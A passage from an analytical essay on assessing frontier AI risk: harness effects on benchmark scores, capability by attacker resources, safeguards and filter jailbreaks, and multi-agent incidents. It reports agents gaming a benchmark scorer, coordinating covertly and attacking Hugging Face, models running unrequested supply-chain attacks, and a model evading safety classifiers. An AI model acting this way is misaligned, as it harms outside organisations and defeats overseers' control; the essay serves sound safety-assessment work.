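| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

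Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent an enhancement tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. A gain can also be high because extra training barely helps on the benchmark, so almost any enhancement looks equivalent to a huge amount of training. This probably affects the dataset behind the thousandfold figure. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark but only about 5 on an easier one. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the estimates from this method were implausibly high.

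The gains also can't simply be multiplied. Two enhancements with a gain of 10 each may fix the same mistakes, in which case their joint gain will be much less than 100.

More recent work has measured newer models directly, although mostly as success rates at a given budget rather than in training compute. AISI tracks the *time horizon* of models on hacking tasks, which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI found that this horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. It doubled faster with the larger budget because newer models make better use of the extra tokens, although they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

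In May 2026 AISI explained that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but make it possible to compare them. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. A test designed for fair comparison may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

### One model, two harnesses

The same conflict appeared in public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. One of the tests that received the most attention was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The nonprofit foundation ARC Prize (not the Alignment Research Center) makes the test and ran it on Astra with two different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on what is happening in the game, carries out the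 model's moves and determines what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward the notes it writes down, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record becomes too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

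Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described why this matters. It reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

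ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the level of reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 percentage points. With the Provider Adapter it changed them by about 3, partly because scores so close to 100% have little room to vary. Astra with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort and the Standard harness by 34 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $18,800 for the best run compared with about $26,100 for the Standard harness. Small differences within a column mean little, since ARC Prize's policy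 is to use a single run rather than an average.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models' scores because the Standard harness gives every model the same interface. A difference between two models' scores is then more likely to come from the models than from the skill of the engineers who built software for them. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. In its view, the Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model performs with the features its developer made for it. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately and labels each one.

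Widely shared reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that companies use in their products. This is reasonable for predicting what customers will experience, and the case is even stronger for testing dangerous capabilities. The Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, so an attacker with an account could probably use them too. An assessor who reported only the Standard result would therefore probably understate what an attacker could do. But the developer's incentives may change with the test. OpenAI benefits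 from a harness that raises a score for general intelligence, whereas a developer that hopes to avoid restrictions benefits from one that lowers a score for hacking.

A high score with a special harness does not always reflect the model's own ability. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness people had built for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness seems to have contained strategies that did not transfer. Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they preserve the model's own work and contain no information about any game. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This result is harder to interpret because the claim comes from the product's maker and the score alone isn't enough to determine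 how much the harness's designers contributed.

A strategy written by people still counts in a risk assessment if it works on the attacker's target. A scaffold that works against only one common type of server could do a lot of damage, even though its success would prove nothing about general intelligence.

### What a given actor can elicit

If the best possible score is out of reach, an assessor needs a question that a test can answer. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This can be written as the earlier maximum with limits on the systems it includes:

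*C*(*m*; *b*, *k*, *t*) = max { *φ*(*s*) : *s* ∈ *S*(*m*), cost(*s*) ≤ *b*, skill(*s*) ≤ *k*, time(*s*) ≤ *t* }.

The actor has a budget *b*, a level of skill *k* and an amount of time *t*, and can use only the systems that fit within all three. For a model that runs on a company's servers, filters and access limits rule out more systems. Restricted assets would need a separate condition, because most are not for sale.

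The table below lists five systems that someone could build on the same model. The figures are invented. The score is the share of tasks the system completes in a simulated break-in. Skill runs from 1 (no special training) to 3 (an experienced team).

| System | Score | Cost | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface, one attempt | 5% | $20 | 1 | 1 day |
| Chat interface, many attempts | 12% | $500 | 1 | 1 week |
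| Published scaffold | 35% | $2,000 | 2 | 2 weeks |
| Purpose-built scaffold with a large token budget | 70% | $200,000 | 3 | 4 months |
| The same scaffold with a retrained model | 80% | $2 million | 3 | 12 months |

A novice with $1,000, skill level 1 and a month can use only the chat interface, so the model's capability for the novice is 12%. A group with $1 million, skill level 3 and six months can build its own scaffold and reach 70%, but would need more money and time to reach 80%. All these figures describe the same model, so an assessor who reported only one would mislead readers concerned about the other actor.

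Suppose someone then packages the published scaffold as a free program that needs no special training and costs $800 to run. The novice's figure rises from 12% to 35%, and the group's stays at 70%. The number of people who could carry out a moderately difficult attack may have grown enormously, even though nobody has released a new model and a test of the best possible performance would show no change.

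Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small, fixed amount of computing power and no outside help. The agent at first solved 58% of a set of security puzzles from a high school competition in a single attempt. With eight hours on one advanced chip, which cost less than $36, they improved on that score by more than 40% in relative terms. The gains were largest where the agent could start again from the same point after a failure, which a real target often prevents, for example by locking an account. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

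Some developers already refer to particular actors in their thresholds, such as the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in the Frontier Model Forum's example. This wording specifies a level of skill but not a budget or a length of time. Two testers could therefore apply the same threshold and reach different results if one gave novices an afternoon and the other gave them six months and money for computing.

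A system's score does not measure what an actor can achieve with it, which also depends on the actor's own skills and resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that a state or laboratory already has many of the resources it needs and AI may supply the few it lacks, whereas a novice may remain far from the goal even with the same help. In one study that CSIS describes, novices using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether the 153 participants could complete a multistage procedure. The novices probably lacked practical skill, which the models could not supply. CSIS recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations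 and states, with and without the model.

An assessor can answer the question with more confidence for a novice than for a state. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than an amateur with few resources. They are much less sure about states, which may have more money and expertise than the evaluators and whose abilities are largely secret. The lower bound is therefore likely to be close to the truth for a novice but may be far below it for a state.

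An estimate of a model's capability also goes out of date, because people keep inventing better scaffolds for models already in use. Davidson and colleagues suggest a *safety buffer*, in which developers introduce protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers also watch public benchmarks and code repositories after release, and repeat their tests when a new technique appears. Continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing during use, would make repeated tests even more necessary.

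This approach is designed to assess misuse by people. If a misaligned model acted on its own, a human attacker's skill would not limit it, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that it might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered. An assessor could treat the model as the actor, with whatever money, tools and time its operator allows. This would define the budget but not the skill level, because the model's skill is what the assessor is trying to measure.

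### Whether the base model remains the main constraint

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that scaffolds and extra computing power do not change the risk very much, because the base model limits what they can achieve. Big Sleep and most other impressive agents used models at or near the frontier. If that pattern continues, an assessor who knows how good the base model is knows most of what matters, and governments can keep focusing on the few companies that train frontier models.

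*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that extra compute at the time of use has diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off. Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of compute in use. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 without losing performance required about 25 times as much compute in use. At the same rate, cutting it by a factor of 100 would require about 630 times as much for each task. Larger models also gained more from each token on long and difficult tasks, which probably matter most for severe harm.

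Goemans and colleagues reply that even if only the best models can do the most dangerous things, non-model gains such as better scaffolds and cheaper computing let more people reach a dangerous level of capability. They accept that assessing models remains necessary and argue that other approaches should complement it. They say only that the relative benefit of concentrating on the model may decline as non-model gains grow.

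The reply is convincing about the floor, and the packaged scaffold in the example above works this way. But the reply does not show that the ceiling depends on anything other than the model. The ARC-AGI-3 results are mixed on this point. With the Standard harness, moving from Sol to Astra added about 55 percentage points, while changing the harness added at most 37 to Astra's best score. The new model made the larger difference, but an assessor who ignored the harness would still have missed more than a third of the games' total score.

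The levelling off that MIRI describes happens at larger budgets with newer models. AISI used up to 100 million tokens in its network exercises and still expected better results from a larger budget. A tester who stops at the budget that was enough for last year's model may record a plateau that the new model would have passed with more tokens.

The weight of the objection depends on the threat. If only a few well-equipped groups could carry out an attack, they are likely to use the best model available and build a good system around it, so their capability will depend largely on the quality of the base model. For fraud or simple break-ins, where the harm grows with the number of attackers, a free, easy-to-use scaffold for an older model could matter more than the next frontier release.

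## Risk before and after safeguards

An attacker gains little from a free scaffold if a filter blocks the requests it sends, but the filter can't stop someone who runs a stolen copy of the model. Some developers therefore assess misuse in two stages. They first test the model with its safeguards removed to estimate the inherent risk, then test whether the safeguards reduce the deployed system's risk enough for release.

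The unit of analysis differs between the two stages: testing before safeguards assesses the model's weights with the tools and prompts that the testers supplied, while testing after safeguards assesses one configuration of the product. A bad result in the first stage does not rule out a release, but it determines how much the safeguards have to achieve. A good result in the first stage can make the second unnecessary for that danger.

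Testers remove the safeguards because a refusal can look like inability. For much of its testing on biological weapons risks in June 2026, Anthropic used an earlier *helpful-only* version of its new model, without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. This version still held back on a small fraction of the tasks, and Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with the finished model's. The company thought neither problem changed its conclusions.

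### One model in several configurations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same finished model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, without the cyber filters, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. In its launch post, Anthropic also announced that selected biology researchers would use the model with the biology and chemistry filters lifted and the cyber filters still on. The two product names therefore covered at least three configurations, each with its own residual risk.

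Anthropic limits direct use of Mythos 5.1, the September version, to vetted people and organisations. It lifts the biology safeguards through one verification programme and planned to lift the cyber safeguards through another. But Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, so an assessor who counted only the vetted users would miss a much larger group who use the same configuration for one narrow purpose.

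Fable's cyber filters work in two steps. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two together determine whether to block the conversation. What happens after a block depends on where Fable is used. In Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. For developers who connect their own software to Fable, the request fails unless they have set up a fallback.

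Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure helps estimate how often customers will notice the filters, but not how much misuse the filters stop, because nearly all sessions come from people with no harmful purpose. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, is a better guide to how much misuse they stop. Anthropic found that the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts on that test, after an average of 27 turns, although nobody was trying to get past them.

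For the September release, Anthropic narrowed the filters. Fable 5.1 lets any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. The company expected far fewer false alarms than at the June launch, but the filters still lowered Fable 5.1's score on a programming benchmark by about five points, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026).

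### Which configuration each result describes

Anthropic chose between the configurations test by test. The table summarises the choices it made in June.

| Subject | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Mostly the helpful-only version, with the final Mythos 5 for some tests |
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Strength of the cyber filters | Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 with very similar filters |
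| Harmful requests in general | Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

The cyber results show how much risk can differ before and after safeguards. In one test, the model had to write working attacks on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The company published no such result for Fable 5, reasoning that it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because the filters fire consistently on these tasks and Opus 4.8 then takes over.

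This inference is sensible for a user who doesn't try to get past the filters. For that user, the filters cut the success rate from 88.4% to about 9%, the rate the public could already get from Opus 4.8. The inference doesn't cover an attacker who gets past the filters, for whom the rate is closer to 88.4%. It also became harder to apply in September. Anthropic repeated it for Fable 5.1, but that version itself now answers questions about vulnerabilities in source code, so the comparison with Opus 4.8 can hold only for tasks the filters still block.

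A fallback model has its own weaknesses. Paddo points out that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, successful attacks ran on the fallback model. A safeguard against one danger had moved some users to a model that was easier to attack in another way. Testing only the new weights would not have revealed this.

The June configurations performed almost identically on harmful requests in general. Anthropic tested them in seven languages on subjects well beyond biology and hacking, and 97.09% of Mythos 5's responses and 96.94% of Fable 5's were harmless, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5 did better, at 98.51%, on Anthropic's consumer website, where the company's standing instructions also apply. The special filters make a large difference in the few fields they cover but hardly any elsewhere.

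The names also changed meaning between releases. In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its production filters on. For the same kind of test in September, it switched those filters off and used the name Fable 5.1 for the model with the website's standing instructions. Someone who compares "Fable" scores across the two releases may therefore be comparing a system with filters to one without.

### The chemical and biological thresholds

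Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and both apply to the model before safeguards. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches *CB-2* if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

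Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it said nobody could be fully confident either way. It judged that, with filters, access controls, monitoring and protection against theft in place, the remaining catastrophic risk was low but not negligible.

The decision on CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, planned how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. The teams wrote their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. However, Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and often went along with flawed plans, even when it had noticed the flaws. Anthropic concluded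 that the model fell short of CB-2. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September. In a similar exercise, the specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Biologists who had tested both models rated the newer one no better than the older one.

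In both releases, Anthropic put broad biology filters on Fable even though the model had not reached CB-2. It did the same for cyberattacks. Both Mythos models are in the lower of its two cyber tiers, because the upper tier is for models that can run whole operations on their own and develop new methods of attack. This caution is sensible when the evidence near a threshold is mixed.

But safeguards can make a developer less careful about assessing a model's risk without them. Anthropic says that once it has measures in place to keep a risk low, it may examine in less detail whether the model has crossed the threshold. That saves effort on a question whose answer would not change the release decision. If the measures later fail, however, the company will need to know how dangerous the model is without them, and it may have only a rough estimate.

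### Whether the filters had earned their credit

Developers can be too quick to assume a safeguard works, because they often know much less about how it performs under attack than about what the model can do. Fable 5 is a useful case for testing this criticism, since Anthropic published a good deal about its own attempts to break the filters.

The company expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not claim that they were unbreakable. It planned to repair them quickly if someone published a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on most or all cyber tasks. The company's own automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Outside testers made around 100,000 attempts in a public competition without finding a universal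 jailbreak.

The competition was weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, whose filters were similar to Fable's but could not be identical because each probe reads the activity of one particular model. A private competition on Fable produced no successful jailbreak but received only 2,000 submissions. Participants lacked the access needed to fully automate their attacks, which a real attacker might have. AISI, which had tested the launch version, got past the filters for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it had made some progress on longer tasks but could not reliably complete them. Its work was still under way when Fable 5 went on sale.

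Within about three weeks of the launch, someone had found a way past the filters, and the US responded with export controls. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 1 July it had restored them with a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the product would resist the next one.

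The episode partly supports the charge. Anthropic had tested its filters harder than many companies test a product, and had warned that they could fail. But it released the system before an important test was finished, and much of its evidence came from a different model. An assessor in June should have counted the filters as reducing the risk, but with a wide margin of error on how much.

Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours attacking the Fable 5.1 product and got no complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, it got one by also using a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models would have done about as well on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the risk. Giving the same testers only the weaker model and comparing the results would test this expectation.

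### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Two days later, the company began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities.

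The Critical rating describes what Astra could do without those restrictions, so it is a first-stage result. Astra was still released to the public, and Anthropic put filters on the public version of Mythos 5.1 despite its lower cyber tier. Although the two companies gave their models very different labels, both offer a restricted product to the public and fuller access to a selected few. The restrictions are therefore a better guide than the label to what the public can do with either model.

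On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software that they depend on. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (TNW, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The targets were outside the task, and AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

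The result is good evidence about the model. In that simulation, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to do something harmful that nobody had requested. This matters wherever people use Astra without classifiers, including inside OpenAI and among any testers for whom the company has turned off the classifiers.

The 29.2% figure comes from runs with the classifiers off, in a scenario that may be rare in ordinary use, so it is not the share of tasks in which the public version attacks outsiders. The public version has classifiers that might stop the attack. If they stopped 95% of these attacks, 1.5% of the same runs would end in one, and if they stopped only half, 14.6% would. Classifiers that are good at recognising malicious requests could do worse here, because the user may have asked for something ordinary. AISI could measure how often the classifiers stop the attack by repeating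 the runs with them on.

OpenAI reported the opposite at launch, saying that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement left out less favourable findings by independent testers, which OpenAI included in Astra's system card. The two pairs of figures come from different tests, so both can be correct. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would conclude that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol, the reverse of what AISI's figures suggest.

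Removing the safeguards also makes testing more dangerous. In an exercise in July, AISI switched off the developers' classifiers and gave seven models access to the open internet, to bring conditions closer to those of a capable attacker. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took the rest. Neither was on sale in the configuration that AISI used, so an assessment limited to the commercial products would have left these incidents out.

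### A sum with two routes to harm

Much of the residual risk can lie outside the product. In an example with invented figures, a model without safeguards would cause 100 units of harm a year, and the safeguards prevent 99% of it. There is also a 2% chance each year that someone steals the weights, in which case the full 100 units of harm occur. The expected harm is therefore about 1 unit a year from the product and 2 units from theft.

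If *H* is the harm without safeguards, *s* the share that the safeguards prevent and *t* the chance of theft, then the expected harm in the first year is

*R* = (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*)*H* + *tH*.

With these figures, *R* is 0.98 + 2, or about 3 units, of which about 2 come from theft. An assessor who examined only the product would report about 1 unit and miss two thirds of the residual risk.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

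| Assumption | Harm through the product | Harm through theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Safeguards prevent 99.9% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Safeguards prevent 95% | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| The chance of theft falls to 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Once the safeguards prevent 99% of the harm, tightening security enough to halve the chance of theft reduces the total by 1 unit, slightly more than the 0.9 units from making the filters ten times as good. Even perfect filters would leave the 2 units that come from theft. But if the safeguards actually prevent only 95% of the harm, the product is again a larger source of harm than theft.

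The choice between 95% and 99% is realistic. Fable 5's filters flagged more than 99% of the ExploitBench attempts, in which nobody tried to evade the filters, and Anthropic's automated attacker failed on 95% of its tasks. Neither figure directly estimates *s*, which is a share of harm. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the product, and 990 careless ones would cause half the harm while 10 skilled ones would cause the other half. Filters that stop every careless attacker and no skilled one would stop 99% of the attackers but only 50% of the harm.

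The chance of theft is at least as hard to estimate. It is the chance that a capable group tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. The 2% in the example could be a 5% chance of an attempt and a 40% chance of success. Anthropic gave no numbers, but its June assessment had the same two parts. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority. The low estimate therefore depended partly on what foreign governments wanted, which can change even if the model doesn't.

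The sum also covers only the first year, and a developer cannot take back stolen weights. If the chance of theft stays at 2% a year, there is a nearly 10% chance that someone will have stolen them by the fifth year. Expected harm in that year would be about 10.5 units if the model was still as dangerous and the rest of the world had not improved its defences. The thief might do more or less harm than the public would have. A state might keep the model for espionage, or it might have the laboratories that most misusers lack.

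### When a safeguard counts

An assessor can credit a safeguard with reducing risk only on the routes to harm where it operates, so the same model may need a different list of safeguards for each route.

| Where the model runs | What an assessor may count | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A public product on the developer's servers | Filters, account checks and monitoring that have held up under attack | Filters that only cooperative testers have tried |
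| Access for vetted users | Vetting, logging and any filters still on | Filters that the developer has lifted for them |
| Published weights | Missing skills that retraining and tools cannot easily supply | Hosted filters, access rules and most refusal training |
| Stolen weights | Security, because it lowers the chance of theft | Everything that depends on the developer's servers |
| Use inside the company | Staff permissions, isolation and monitoring | Filters that apply only to customers |

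The case for letting safeguards lower a risk estimate is strongest when the developer hosts the model, partly because the developer can repair a safeguard after it fails. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It could also withdraw Fable 5 and return it with a better filter. Neither would have been possible if the company had published the weights.

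Even for a hosted product, the evidence about a safeguard has to come from the version on sale or one shown to be similar. The attackers in the test should have as much time, skill and automation as those the assessor is worried about. If they had less, the assessor should assume that the safeguard stops a smaller share of the harm than the test suggests.

A developer's staff may use a new model for weeks before any customer does, and customer filters may not apply to them. Safety then depends more on monitoring. Anthropic reported in September that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. This is reassuring about the cases that monitoring can detect, but the true rate could be higher, because the same assessment found that Mythos 5.1 was among the company's best models at completing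 hidden side tasks without detection.

The argument for counting safeguards is strong despite these difficulties. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group because it did not yet have filters it trusted. Two months later it released Fable 5, which offered similar abilities to everyone, except in the fields that the new filters covered. If regulators had judged the release only by what the model could do without safeguards, Fable 5 would have looked as dangerous as an unfiltered version, and Anthropic would have had less reason to build the filters.

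The assessment should still include the result without safeguards, because it shows how much harm becomes possible if they fail. Fable 5's filters went from sufficient to insufficient in about three weeks while the weights stayed the same. If an assessor reports only the residual risk, readers cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one behind a good filter, and the two call for very different spending on security.

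## Units larger than one system

A developer can test every product it sells and still miss harm that begins elsewhere in the company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the agents to measure hacking skill and intended each one to work alone. To understand what happened, an assessor has to examine both the agents as a group and the company running them.

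### Many agents acting together

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

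OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that other agents were running alongside them. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers.

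The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the others. METR found that agents working this way reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

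Tests of a single agent could have predicted some of this. A tester could give an agent an impossible task and see whether it cheats, or show it invented messages from other agents proposing an attack on an outside company and count how often it joins. The tester would have to repeat each test many times, because copies of a model do not all respond alike. METR describes agents that joined the real attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

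A small number of tests would probably have missed the first step. If each of *N* isolated agents has a chance *p* of setting up a shared channel, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose an isolated agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a channel through which agents can write to each other. A tester who runs 100 such agents has less than a 10% chance of seeing this happen, but with 20,000 agents it is almost certain. This calculation stops applying once a channel exists, because an agent that finds the channel is no longer isolated. Its behaviour then depends on what other agents have written, which no test of an isolated agent can reproduce.

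Such tests would also have revealed little about what the group could achieve. A tester can partly measure this by building a scaffold that coordinates several copies of a model, but the scaffold's designer decides which copies communicate and what each one does, whereas these agents settled that among themselves. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. If it surprised someone who studies such behaviour professionally, a routine assessment would probably not have anticipated it.

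The choice of which model to assess also mattered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the main participant was an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An assessment of Sol alone would therefore have covered only a minor participant.

The investigation has limits. The transcripts were long and numerous, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agreement with OpenAI put the effectiveness of the company's safeguards outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies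 from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Effects across many systems

Goemans and colleagues use "collective capability" for what emerges when many AI systems interact, and they argue that nobody can predict it from one model. Agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. In financial markets, one agent's mistake could set off a chain of reactions by others. A flaw that is trivial in one product could become serious if most of an industry depends on the same model. Different models that are individually acceptable can also jointly enable harm that none would enable alone.

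The right unit for these risks is sometimes larger than any one company. A bank regulator worried about trading agents needs to know how many banks use the same model and how their agents react to each other. No developer could learn this by testing its own products.

### Brundage's case for the organisation

An assessor can get much further within one company. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, written when OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were current models, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued for using the company as the unit of analysis. He wanted people to ask less often whether o3 was safe and more often whether OpenAI would cause a catastrophe. He thought the move from assessing models to assessing systems had been an improvement but had not gone far enough.

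His first argument is that a company's security practices, such as how quickly it installs software updates and whether employees can open work accounts on their personal phones, affect how easily someone can steal any of its models. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of theft, two thirds of the expected harm came from stolen weights. An assessor would have to estimate that chance from the company's practices, and could use much of the same evidence for every model the company stores.

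Brundage also uses the argument from missing context. Requests for flaws in one open-source program may come from its maintainers or from a government agency that wants to attack its users. A company's investigators can look into who owns the accounts and ask the authorities for advice. A test of the product will not show whether the company has such a team or how good it is.

Internal use is another reason to assess units larger than one system. A company may keep its strongest model for its own research and sell only smaller models derived from it. Outsiders who examine models only shortly before launch may then never examine the strongest one. The Hugging Face incident greatly strengthened this argument, because OpenAI's internal model did most of the damage during an evaluation unrelated to a launch.

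Brundage calls deliberate deception "the Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests, so more careful testing under the same conditions would not have exposed the fraud. An AI company could likewise give testers a safer version of its system than the one its customers use. To detect this, an inspector would need internal documents, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Most companies probably show testers the real product, but Brundage is thinking of high-stakes cases with little trust, such as an agreement between rival militaries.

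His remaining two arguments are less convincing. He says that organisations change more slowly than their products, so regulators and auditors with limited staff can assess them better. When he wrote, Anthropic had updated its safety policy at most four times and released more than four systems. But it issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were minor, though Anthropic says the May version revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company's written commitments no longer change slowly, though its security habits and culture still may.

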